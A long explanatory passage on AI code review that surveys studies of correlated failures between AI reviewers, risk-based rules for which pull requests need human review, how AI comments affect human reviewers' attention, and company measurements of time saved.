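CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people worry about coding agents checking their own work. 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, so the 47% doesn't mean that no human is involved. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. If neither the author nor the reviewer knows the details, the AI review has to catch more problems.

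An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are likely to go wrong in the same places because they have the same design and learned from the same data. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 bugs out of 100. If their misses are independent, only about 9 bugs get past both, but if they always miss the same bugs, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 30 remain.

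Two recent studies tested whether AI models fail independently when they write code. Both drew on a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using models from several companies, and tested each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

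Much of this came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a straight line, the circle through them is much larger than needed to cover them. Agents from different companies made this error in all three programming languages. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

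Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that failures overlap more among solutions from the same model than among solutions from different models. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of three solutions from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. The overlap was strongest on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where one would most want a second opinion.

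These experiments concern writing, though, and a model might notice a mistake while reading that it would have made while writing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted 150 errors in them. Together, two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. These percentages are rough because an automatic matching procedure did the scoring and nobody checked it by hand.

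*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the reviewer's ability matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and then both models reviewed both sets of solutions without running the code.

| Writer | Solutions that worked before review | After review by the same model | After review by the other model |
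|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own work, even though the reviewer shared the author's blind spots. When it reviewed solutions by Claude, the stronger model, it repaired 3 faulty ones but broke 13 that had worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method with a new one that failed. The reviewer in this experiment had to submit a finished program, so its mistakes became part of the result. In a pull request, the author can reject a bad suggestion, so the damage would probably be smaller.

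CRBugBench adds another comparison, on more realistic code. Yang and colleagues combined three separate reviews into one. In one version, all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the other they came from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Compared with a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol, the same-model version raised recall@5 by 3.5 points and the mixed version by 2.5, and each cost about three and a half times as much. The difference between the two versions is small, but there's no sign here that using different models helped.

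These results suggest choosing the strongest available reviewer first and considering its model family second. A different model of similar strength might find some additional bugs, but it can't supply information that neither model has. In the Selenium case, models from two competing companies all accepted the same misleading explanation. If nobody has told the AI that the shop's servers use universal time, buying a second AI from another vendor is an unreliable way to find out.

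### Which changes need a human

In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports merging without human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes. Harjot Gill, the CEO of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage could spread, no matter who wrote them. He would have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, access rights, database structure or interfaces that other teams rely on. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit merge without human review, though Gill has a commercial interest because the company sells an AI code reviewer.

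How likely an AI reviewer is to miss a bug is a separate question from how much harm the bug would do. Suppose a team merges 200 PRs a month without human review, and 10 of them contain a bug. An AI that finds 72% of bugs lets about 3 through, and one that finds 46% lets through about 5. The team could accept either number if the bugs are misaligned buttons. If they are wrong charges on customers' cards, even 3 a month is too many, and a better AI reviewer wouldn't soon bring the number low enough.

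This suggests asking about the cost first, and then about the conditions in which agents tend to fail:

1. Could a bug in this change cost people money, expose or destroy data, give someone the wrong access, or break software that other teams depend on? If so, a human who knows that part of the system reviews the whole change.
2. If not, does judging any part of it take knowledge that the AI doesn't have, such as what customers expect or how a page feels to use? If so, a human reviews those parts and the description, and leaves the rest to the AI and the automatic tests.
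3. If not, is the change small, of a single kind, and easy to undo? If so, the author can merge it after the AI review and the tests. If it's too large or mixed, the author splits it up or asks a human to review it.

A team can usually decide whether a change needs a human reviewer from the list of changed files, the number of changed lines and a short statement by the author. A serious finding by the AI is a good reason to add a human reviewer, even to a change that would otherwise have skipped human review, but the team should not drop a human reviewer because the AI made no comments.

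The discount-code fix from the online shop determines what customers pay, so under the first question it gets a full human review, even though a rule based on size would let its dozen lines through without one. It also meets two of the conditions under which agents do badly: it fixes an earlier bug, and the time-zone problem isn't visible in the changed lines. Going by the odds ratios above, these two conditions together would reduce a 70% chance of detection to about 32%, though the small size of the change would help somewhat. The reviewer should be someone who knows how the shop handles dates.

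Now suppose another developer redesigns the page where customers see their past orders. The PR contains 300 lines of layout code and tests, plus a new rule that hides orders more than two years old. The change doesn't involve money, and the team can restore the old page in minutes. But some customers may need old orders for warranty claims, a need that isn't recorded in the code, and agents are relatively bad at noticing usability problems. So the change gets a partial review, in which a colleague reads the description, the two-year rule and its test, opens the page on a phone, and skips the layout code. A bug in the layout code will reach customers if the AI and the tests both miss it. The author could also make both changes easier to review by putting the two-year rule in its own PR.

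The last example corrects a misspelled word on a help page. It can merge without a human reviewer because it changes one line of text, anyone can see whether it's right, and undoing it takes a minute. The author is still responsible for it. In the LeadDev survey, the most common view, at 48%, was that the person who requests a change is responsible for it when AI does everything else. But being short isn't enough for a change to skip human review. A one-line edit to a configuration file can take down the whole shop, and the reason may be in a part of the system that the PR doesn't show.

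Codebases will differ in how small a change must be to skip human review, and a team can use its own history to find its threshold. Yang and colleagues recommend building a private version of their benchmark. The team collects bugs it fixed over the past year, traces each one back to the PR that introduced it, and runs its AI reviewer on those old PRs with the later history removed. If the AI finds nearly all the bugs in small, single-purpose changes, the team has some grounds for letting more of those changes skip human review. It should repeat the test when the model changes, since most of the upgraded models in CRBugBench also missed some bugs that the older model had found. For a company with a large private codebase, even a few dozen of its own bugs are probably a better guide than the 71.9% figure from open source.

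## How seeing the AI's comments changes the human's review

Sending a risky change to a human reviewer only helps if that person still notices what the AI missed. A controlled experiment with professional developers suggests that people read code differently after seeing an AI review, so the AI's findings may not simply add to what they would have found alone. Developers who started from an AI review seem to have found few of the planted problems that it had missed.

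### An experiment with planted issues

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). Of these, 28 were working professionals and one was a former professional who had returned to university. The developers had a median of ten years' programming experience, and 25 had reviewed other people's code before.

The developers reviewed small programs, such as a maze generator, a tic-tac-toe game and a to-do list manager. The six programs each had a Java and a Python version, and the versions were 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers planted 48 issues in the 12 versions, between one and seven in each. Roughly 30% were functional bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The others made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The researchers avoided bugs that crash the program because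 these are too easy to notice.

Each developer agreed to review three programs, one under each of these conditions:

- **No AI review.** The developer read the program and wrote comments from scratch.
- **GPT-4 review.** The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, for a detailed review of the program. The developer started with its comments already in place.
- **Complete review.** The researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developer that it was automatic. This simulated a future AI that finds everything important.

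The AI's comments appeared in the editor where the developers wrote their own, and the developers could delete, reword or add to them. Some people dropped out, so the researchers analysed only 72 of the 96 completed reviews. They chose 24 per condition so that every condition covered the same programs equally often.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the developer started with (mean) | 0 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
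| Issues the developer kept (mean) | 0 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Time per review (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

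### What the developers did with the AI's comments

On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues in GPT-4's review. (Dividing the totals in the table gives only 81%, so they must have deleted a larger share of the issues in longer reviews.) The researchers take this to mean that the developers considered most of the comments valid. But a comment stayed unless a developer decided to delete it, so some of the 89% may well be comments that nobody bothered to remove. Crupi and colleagues judged only about 40% of ChatGPT's additional comments meaningful, though they used different code and a newer version of the model.

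Many of the additional issues were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the others that people had found without AI averaged 1.8, and the others that GPT-4 had raised averaged 1.6. The raters' agreement was fairly weak, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments addressed a similar number of lines but averaged 28 sentences instead of 16, which gives the code's author more to read.

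The most important result is that developers who started from GPT-4's reviews ended up with no more of the planted issues than developers without AI. The median was 50% in both groups, even though GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the issues on average. The AI's findings therefore mostly replaced the developers' own instead of adding to them.

As a group, developers who started from an AI review also commented on fewer different parts of the code. The 24 reviews without AI covered 484 distinct lines, and the 24 that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, so the difference comes from overlap between reviewers. Those who received the same AI review tended to stay near the lines it mentioned, while those without one picked out different places. For example, three developers who reviewed the Java number-conversion program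 without AI raised eight issues in places that only one of them commented on, compared with three such issues among three developers who had GPT-4's review. A second reviewer is therefore less useful if both start from the same AI review, which matters for teams that assign two reviewers to their most important changes.

Seeing the AI's review didn't save reviewers time. The experiment doesn't show that it slowed them down either, because the differences weren't statistically significant after the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as obvious measurement errors. A few very slow reviews probably raised the mean for GPT-4, since its median is only five minutes above the median for reviews without AI.

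Developers who received the complete review spent 17 minutes on average reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote every comment themselves. All the comments in the review were correct, but the developers who received it didn't know that, so they had to check them. A better AI won't eliminate this extra time unless reviewers stop checking.

Developers were about as confident in their reviews in the condition where they typically reported half of the planted issues as in the one where they typically reported all of them. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the review is complete.

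### Estimating what the reviewers stopped finding

One way to measure the human contribution is to count the issues in the developers' final reviews and subtract those they kept from the review they were given. This leaves 4.7 issues of their own with GPT-4's review and 5.6 with the complete review, compared with 7.7 without AI. Developers seem to find two or three fewer issues themselves when they are given an AI review.

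But some of these findings aren't lost. If the AI has already listed a problem that a reviewer would have spotted alone, the reviewer has no reason to write it down again, so the number of human findings goes down although nobody has overlooked anything.

This overlap can explain nearly the whole difference for the complete review. The programs contained four planted issues on average, and people without AI found about half of them, so about two of their 7.7 findings were planted issues and 5.7 were something else. The developers with the complete review already had all the planted issues and added 5.6 others, so seeing the review may not have reduced how many other issues they found.

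For GPT-4's review, the overlap would have to be three of 7.7 issues, or 39%, to explain the whole drop. The paper doesn't report the overlap. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, the rate of full matches was 10%, and the rate of full or partial matches was 23%. If the overlap here was in that range, the developers really lost one or two issues per review. This is only a rough guess, since those rates come from other code.

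The planted issues allow a better estimate, because they were the same in every condition. Let *a* be the AI's recall, the share of the defects that it finds. Let *h′* be the human's recall on the defects that the AI missed, after seeing its comments. If the human keeps everything the AI got right, the share of defects that the two find together is:

*D* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h′*

GPT-4 found 42% of the issues (*a* = 0.42). Developers working alone found half of all issues. If they had also found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, the combined detection rate *D* would have been 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71. The observed rate was 0.50. Solving 0.50 = 0.42 + 0.58*h′* gives an *h′* of about 0.14, which means the developers found about one in seven of the issues GPT-4 missed.

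The 0.14 is only a rough estimate. The 0.42 is a mean and the 0.50 is a median, which can differ a lot when a program has only a few issues. The developers also deleted about a tenth of GPT-4's comments. If they deleted correct comments at the same rate, *h′* rises to about 0.22.

The issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people. If developers working alone would have found only 30% of them, the expected *D* would be 0.59 instead of 0.71, and the AI's comments would explain less of the shortfall. The paper doesn't report how often the developers without AI found these issues, but the researchers have published their data, so someone could check.

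Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience. In this model, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review. Based on the standard error, the true odds with the review could be from half to double those without it. For an issue that developers find 50% of the time on their own, this means a chance between 33% and 66%, which is a very wide range but still below 71%.

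### When a distracted human does harm

The developers with GPT-4's review seem to have looked less carefully for what it had missed, but they did no worse overall than those without it. Whether a team gains or loses from an AI first pass depends on how *D* compares with *h*, the share of defects that the human finds without AI. Setting *a* + (1 − *a*)*h′* equal to *h* and solving for *h′* gives the break-even point:

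*h′* = (*h* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

A reviewer working alone might find half of all defects (*h* = 0.5). If the AI finds 72%, about what Yang and colleagues measured for the best agent on open-source code, the break-even point is below zero, because the AI and the human together find more than the human would alone even if the human adds nothing. If the AI finds 42%, as GPT-4 did, the human has to find 14% of what's left, which is roughly what the developers in the experiment found. If the AI finds only 10%, *h′* has to stay above 0.44, so the human must read almost as carefully as if the AI weren't there.

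An AI's recall varies by kind of defect, however, so a team should consider the break-even point separately for each kind. Suppose there are 100 bugs, of which 60 are visible in the code and 40 can be recognized only with knowledge of the business. A reviewer working alone finds half of each kind. The AI finds 90% of the visible bugs and 10% of the others. A reviewer who has seen the AI's comments finds one in six of the bugs the AI missed.

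| | Bugs | Human alone | AI alone | Added by the human after seeing the AI's comments | AI and human together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | 60 | 30 | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Depend on knowing the business | 40 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 58 | 7 | 65 |

The team now catches 65 bugs instead of 50, but only half as many as before of the bugs that depend on knowing the business. If those include wrong charges on customers' cards, the team may be worse off, even though it would probably conclude from the total that the AI is a success.

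The shop's time-zone problem belongs in the second row. A reviewer who focuses on the AI's three comments has less reason to consider what "31 March" means in California. The AI's good work on the checkout page concerns a different defect, so it doesn't make up for this.

### Earlier experiments on comments and file order

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether seeing another human reviewer's comment makes a reviewer overlook other bugs. In the experiment, 85 people, two thirds of them programmers by occupation, each reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Some participants saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers then counted who found the other two bugs.

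In the first change, the matching bugs were failures to handle an empty value, which reviewers often don't look for. Of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the second change, the matching bugs were mistakes in unusual cases of a calculation, which reviewers normally do look for. The comment made no clear difference there, as 10 of the 22 reviewers who saw it found the second bug, compared with 8 of the 25 who didn't.

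The researchers expected the comment to distract people from the other kind of bug, but found no significant loss. They concluded that existing comments are useful reminders and that there was no reason to hide them. Across the two changes, 27 of the 43 people who saw a comment found the other bug (63%), compared with 30 of the 42 who didn't see one (71%). Chance could easily produce this difference, but an experiment of this size could also miss a real loss of eight points, so the lack of a significant loss is weaker evidence than it sounds.

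The reminder effect is a benefit of AI first passes because it can raise *h′* above the human's usual recall for some kinds of bugs. For example, if the AI points out one unhandled empty value, the reviewer may start looking for others.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) changed only the order of the files. Their 106 participants reviewed five short files, with one bug in the first and a different bug in the last. One bug gave a discount only to customers above membership level 2, when level 2 customers should have received it too. Of the participants who saw this file first, 34 of 56 (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) of those who saw it last. The order made no significant difference for the other bug, a missing instruction that caused the program to charge too much for shipping. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6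 minutes and the last for 6.1.

These experiments support Tufano and colleagues' finding that a reviewer's attention partly follows what the review tool displays. Their results differ on whether reviewers then miss other bugs. Spadini and colleagues found no clear loss, while the developers with GPT-4's review apparently missed a lot. The amount of material could explain the difference, since a review with nine issues looks complete, whereas one correct comment leaves most of the code still to be examined. A long review also takes a while to check, and the participants in the file-order experiment had less time for whatever came last. The developers may also have trusted an AI differently from a colleague, though none of the experiments compared the two.

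People are bad at telling whether these effects influence them. About three quarters of the participants in the file-order experiment said that the position of the bugs hadn't influenced whether they found them. Others made the opposite mistake. In the second change that Spadini and colleagues used, the comment made no measurable difference, but half of the ten people who had seen it and found the matching bug said that it had influenced them extremely. A team therefore can't find out whether its reviewers rely too much on AI review by asking them. Similarly, 46% of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues say they often worry about relying on it, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them actually rely on it too much.

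### Whether the result still applies

GPT-4 is an old model, and current AI reviewers find far more defects. By the formula, the human's lapses do less harm on average when *a* is higher. The complete review supports this, since people who received it kept everything in it and missed almost none of the defects the researchers had planted. But their results show that even a perfect AI review doesn't necessarily save time. Real AI reviewers are also improving unevenly, so *a* will still be low for some defects.

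The length of the AI's review may matter as much as its quality. The developers with the complete review started with four issues and added about as many others as people working alone would be expected to find. Those with GPT-4's review started with about nine, many of them minor, and probably added fewer. If a long list of small points uses up people's attention, the shorter reviews some products now produce should interfere less with their own search for issues, unless they take a very short review as a sign that the code is fine.

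The developers also reviewed small, unfamiliar programs in full, rather than changes to a codebase they worked on. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Nobody can read all of a large pull request with equal care, so the AI's comments might have even more influence on where reviewers look. But a reviewer who owns the code knows where it tends to break and may look there first, whatever the AI has written. That is one more reason to give risky changes to someone who knows the area.

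In the experiment, developers saw the AI's comments before any code author had acted on them. This resembles the upfront version that Aðalsteinsson and colleagues tried at WirelessCar, in which the reviewer receives the AI's review directly. If the author has already fixed or answered the comments, the reviewer has less to check, and the timings above don't apply.

Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have had no experience with automated review and so couldn't judge how far to trust it. More experience might help people discover what the AI tends to miss. It might also make them careless, and practice alone didn't eliminate complacency in the older research on automation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers some evidence for the pessimistic view. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As they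 gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The size of the pull requests stayed the same, and approval of human-written ones in the same repositories fell. The study was observational and looked at AI-written code rather than AI comments. Some reviewers may simply have learned which changes deserved their trust, but the results don't suggest that people become more watchful with practice.

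### What other researchers have found since

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2024 experiment with a newer model. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still relied on that experiment for evidence of how AI reviews affect human reviewers. The same month, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) called for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written code.

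The closest thing to a second test is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which came out a few months before the first. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to criticise code, then paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code ChatGPT had written. Some of the contractors started with the AI's critique already filled in. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

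Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. People with AI help wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than the AI's own. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the AI. So the humans helped filter the AI's findings but found little that it had missed, which corresponds to an *h′* near zero. People with AI help still did better than people alone because the AI was better than people at this task, as the break-even formula would predict. The code samples were short, and a rating of comprehensiveness isn't the same as recall, but the pattern is much like the one in the later experiment.

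*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a related kind of oversight. In the experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes a defect that passed them. People readily noticed the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident. In some cases, this was because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the problem. One person the researchers had interviewed beforehand said that a visible AI mistake "snapped me out of it", but an AI review that overlooks a bug doesn't give the human reviewer that warning.

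*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured the mental workload of 20 developers as they tried to understand code with and without AI help. It timed their responses to a separate signal, since people respond more slowly when they are concentrating hard. AI help clearly changed their response times but not their own ratings of their workload, which is another reason to distrust what reviewers report about how an AI affects them.

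Two recent studies concern what reviewers believe about who wrote the code, but neither tests what happens when an AI has already commented on it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 people as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reused three code samples from Spadini's research and found that the author's job title biased reviewers' ratings, but a label disclosing the use of AI didn't.

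### Whether to hide the comments until the human has finished

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing AI comments only after the reviewer has inspected the code. Crupi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, give the same advice.

Suppose a reviewer who reads the code before the AI's comments finds 50% of the defects the AI misses, and one who has already seen the comments finds 14%. Reading the code first then catches an additional 36% of the defects the AI misses. If the AI finds 42% of all defects, the formula gives a gain of 21 defects out of every 100. The gain is 10 if the AI finds 72%, and 32 if it finds only 10%. Reading the code first therefore matters less as AI reviewers improve, except for the kinds of defects they still rarely catch.

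But nobody in the experiment reviewed the code first and read the AI's comments afterwards, so the advice is an inference from what went wrong when the comments came first. A reviewer who knows that an AI will check the code later might read it less carefully. The researchers also admit that this order would not save the reviewer time. And the reviewer would lose the benefit of the reminders that Spadini and colleagues found so effective, unless the reviewer goes back to the code after reading the AI's comments.

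This is probably not worth it for most changes. It makes sense where a missed bug would be expensive and the AI is likely to miss it, as with the shop's discount codes. For other changes, private pre-review also hides the AI's comments from the reviewer, so it gives some of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. The reviewer may still read less carefully because they assume an AI has already checked the code, and nobody has measured how much this matters.

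A reviewer can also write down two or three concerns before opening the AI's comments. Researchers who study how people use AI call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about a problem before they see the AI's answer. It takes a minute or two, and it would at least show whether the reviewer had any concerns that the AI's comments left out.

A team can also steer reviewers deliberately. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first, or having the author point out where to start. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, a single comment about a kind of bug that people tend to forget raised the share of reviewers who found another bug of that kind from 12% to 62%. The shop could have its review tool add the question "Whose time zone applies?" to every change that involves dates, so the reviewer would see it next to the AI's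 three comments.

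## Counting the time saved and the time added

Developers in the GPT-4 experiment spent no less time on a review when they started from the AI's comments, but several companies report that pull requests have gone through much faster since they installed an AI reviewer. Both findings can be true because the companies mostly measure how long a pull request stays open, and for much of that time nobody is working on it.

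### Four measures of time

Suppose the author opens the PR for the discount-code fix at 10 a.m. on Monday. The AI comments at 10:05, and the author spends 27 minutes on its three points. The reviewer is in meetings until 3 p.m., then reads the change for 24 minutes and asks about time zones. The author takes 20 minutes to make the correction. Early on Tuesday the reviewer spends 6 minutes on the new lines and approves them, and the author merges the change at 10 a.m.

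| Measure | In this example | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first comment | 5 minutes | How soon the author has something to act on | When a person looks at the change, or whether the comment is any use |
| Time from opening to closing | 24 hours | How long the change is held up | How much anybody worked |
| Reviewer's working minutes | 30 minutes | How much of the reviewer's day the change takes up | Mental effort, or whether the reviewer skipped something |
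| Author's working minutes | 47 minutes | How much work the review makes for the author | Whether that work improved the code |

If the reviewer had been free at 11 a.m., the PR could have closed the same day with the same amount of work. The author could also have spent another hour on the AI's comments that morning without delaying anything.

Companies tend to report the time to first comment and the time to closing, probably because the review platform records both automatically. The time to first comment is the easiest to improve. Atlassian reports that its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, cut the average wait for a first comment on a pull request from 18 hours to zero. Any AI that comments immediately will do that, even if its comments are useless and the first human comment still takes 18 hours. An early comment can help the author while the change is fresh in mind, but the time to first comment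 doesn't measure the reviewer's workload.

The wait made up 26% of the time from opening to merging, so removing it entirely could shorten the total by about a quarter. Atlassian reports a 45% reduction, so the rest must have come from something else, such as fewer rounds of review or other changes at the company that year.

### The Beko study

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened after three projects at Beko adopted an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. Beko makes home appliances and doesn't sell AI reviewers, and its software division has 238 people. Some of the researchers worked at Beko, one as a manager, but those from outside the company wrote up the results.

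The study covers 4,335 PRs, of which 1,568 came after AI review began. The average time from opening to closing rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The AI left an average of 3.65 comments per PR. Human reviewers left 0.31 per PR before AI review began and 0.28 after, a difference that chance could explain.

| | Closing time before | Closing time after | Human comments per PR before | Human comments per PR after |
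|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The three projects had quite different results, which the averages hide. In Project 1, PRs took longer to close and people commented twice as much. In Project 3, PRs took ten hours longer and people commented about as often as before. In Project 2, closing time halved and human comments fell by nearly 80%, which could mean either that AI review saved work or that reviewers stopped reading carefully.

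Cihan and colleagues suggest that PRs took longer because authors had to deal with the AI's comments. But the extra 2 hours 28 minutes, spread over 3.65 comments, comes to about 40 minutes per comment, which is too long to plausibly be all working time. If the AI did cause the delay, it probably did so by adding waiting time, for example when an author put the PR aside and returned to it later.

The AI may also not have caused the change. The study compares each project with its own past, so the AI's effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Much of the data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. In May 2024 Beko also began requiring authors to label how they had handled each comment before they could merge, which is extra work.

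The overall average also depends on how many PRs each project contributed. Project 3 was far slower than Project 1 even before it had an AI reviewer. If ten percent of all PRs had shifted from Project 1 to Project 3, the average would have risen by an hour and three quarters without any PR taking longer. Such a shift can't explain the increases within Projects 1 and 3, but it makes the overall average hard to interpret.

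A comparison group would have helped show how closing times were changing without the AI reviewer. Seven other projects at Beko could have provided one, since they didn't adopt the reviewer until around June 2024. The researchers left them out because they had too little data from after the adoption.

Code authors marked 73.8% of 1,408 labelled AI comments as "Resolved", a label meant to show that they had made the suggested change. The share was 55% in Project 1 and 90% in Project 3. These figures probably overstate how many suggestions authors adopted. About 1,040 comments were marked as resolved, but the researchers counted only 88 commits (saved sets of edits) between the AI's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after it. One commit can settle several comments, but the researchers acknowledge that some authors may have used the label for suggestions they didn't adopt.

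The study's most useful figure for other teams may be the average of 0.31 comments per PR that Beko's reviewers left before the company adopted AI review. They wrote so few comments that an AI could save them very little of that work. After adoption, PR authors received about thirteen AI comments for every one from a person.

### What Microsoft and Atlassian report

The favourable figures come from companies that sell AI review. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) reports that the median time to complete a PR fell by 10–20% across 5,000 repositories that had adopted its internal AI reviewer. The product manager who led the tool's development wrote the article, and Microsoft used what it learned from the tool in GitHub's Copilot review product. The article attributes the figure to "early experiments and data science studies" but doesn't explain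 what the researchers compared. A reduction of this size is believable, but readers can't check it, and it concerns how long PRs stayed open rather than how much time people spent reviewing them.

Atlassian's evidence is much better documented. In *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a year in which the tool, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran on more than 1,900 of the company's repositories. They compared 43,633 pull requests that received AI comments with 42,981 that didn't.

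| | With AI comments | Without AI comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from opening to completion | 14.35 hours | 20.73 hours | −30.8% |
| Human comments per PR (mean) | 2.87 | 4.45 | −35.6% |

These PRs were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The AI comments only where it finds something to comment on, and a filter removes comments that seem wrong or vague, so PRs with AI comments may have differed from the others before review. They could have been easier or harder, so the bias could go either way.

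The researchers therefore also compared weekly figures from the year before the tool became widely available with those from the 24 weeks after. Completion times and human comments both fell after the introduction, which makes it less likely that the result comes only from comparing different kinds of PR. But like the Beko study, this analysis is weakened by the lack of a comparison group.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues use the number of human comments as a measure of human effort. But, as at Beko, that number would also fall if reviewers read less carefully. The AI left an average of 2.1 comments per PR, more than the 1.6 human comments that disappeared, so PR authors had at least as many comments to read as before. About 39% of the AI's comments led to a code change, compared with 44% of the human ones.

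Atlassian put the tool on general sale in October 2025 and uses the 30.8% to advertise it. It also advertises the 45% mentioned earlier and a 32% reduction, from 4.18 to 2.85 days, for customers who tried an early version. These figures aren't interchangeable, because the 45% starts from a median of more than three days, while PRs without AI comments in the research paper took less than one day.

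### What developers say about their own time

Developers who use AI reviewers mostly believe the tools save time. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% thought it had made it slower. At Beko, 10 of 22 developers thought automated review had sped up development and only 3 thought it had slowed it down, although pull requests were staying open longer. The developers may have been thinking of something other than closing time, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat such answers as measurements.

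In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers at the telecommunications company to use an internal review tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four of the nine agreed that it saved them time. Two used it regularly, five sometimes and two only once. Developers said that unsatisfactory reviews merely explained the code (four developers), focused on irrelevant areas (three) or were factually wrong (two).

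The researchers called the result encouraging, but they didn't time anyone, and their tool used small open models that were already dated. The low use may be more informative than the opinions, because a developer who opens a tool once in fifteen days probably doesn't expect it to save much time.

### Trials with a comparison group

Google ran one of the few experiments that measured working time. In July 2023 it switched on an AI reviewer called AutoCommenter for a randomly chosen half of its developers. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) report a slight increase in coding speed but no significant change in the total duration of reviews, the time developers actively spent on them, or the number of rounds.

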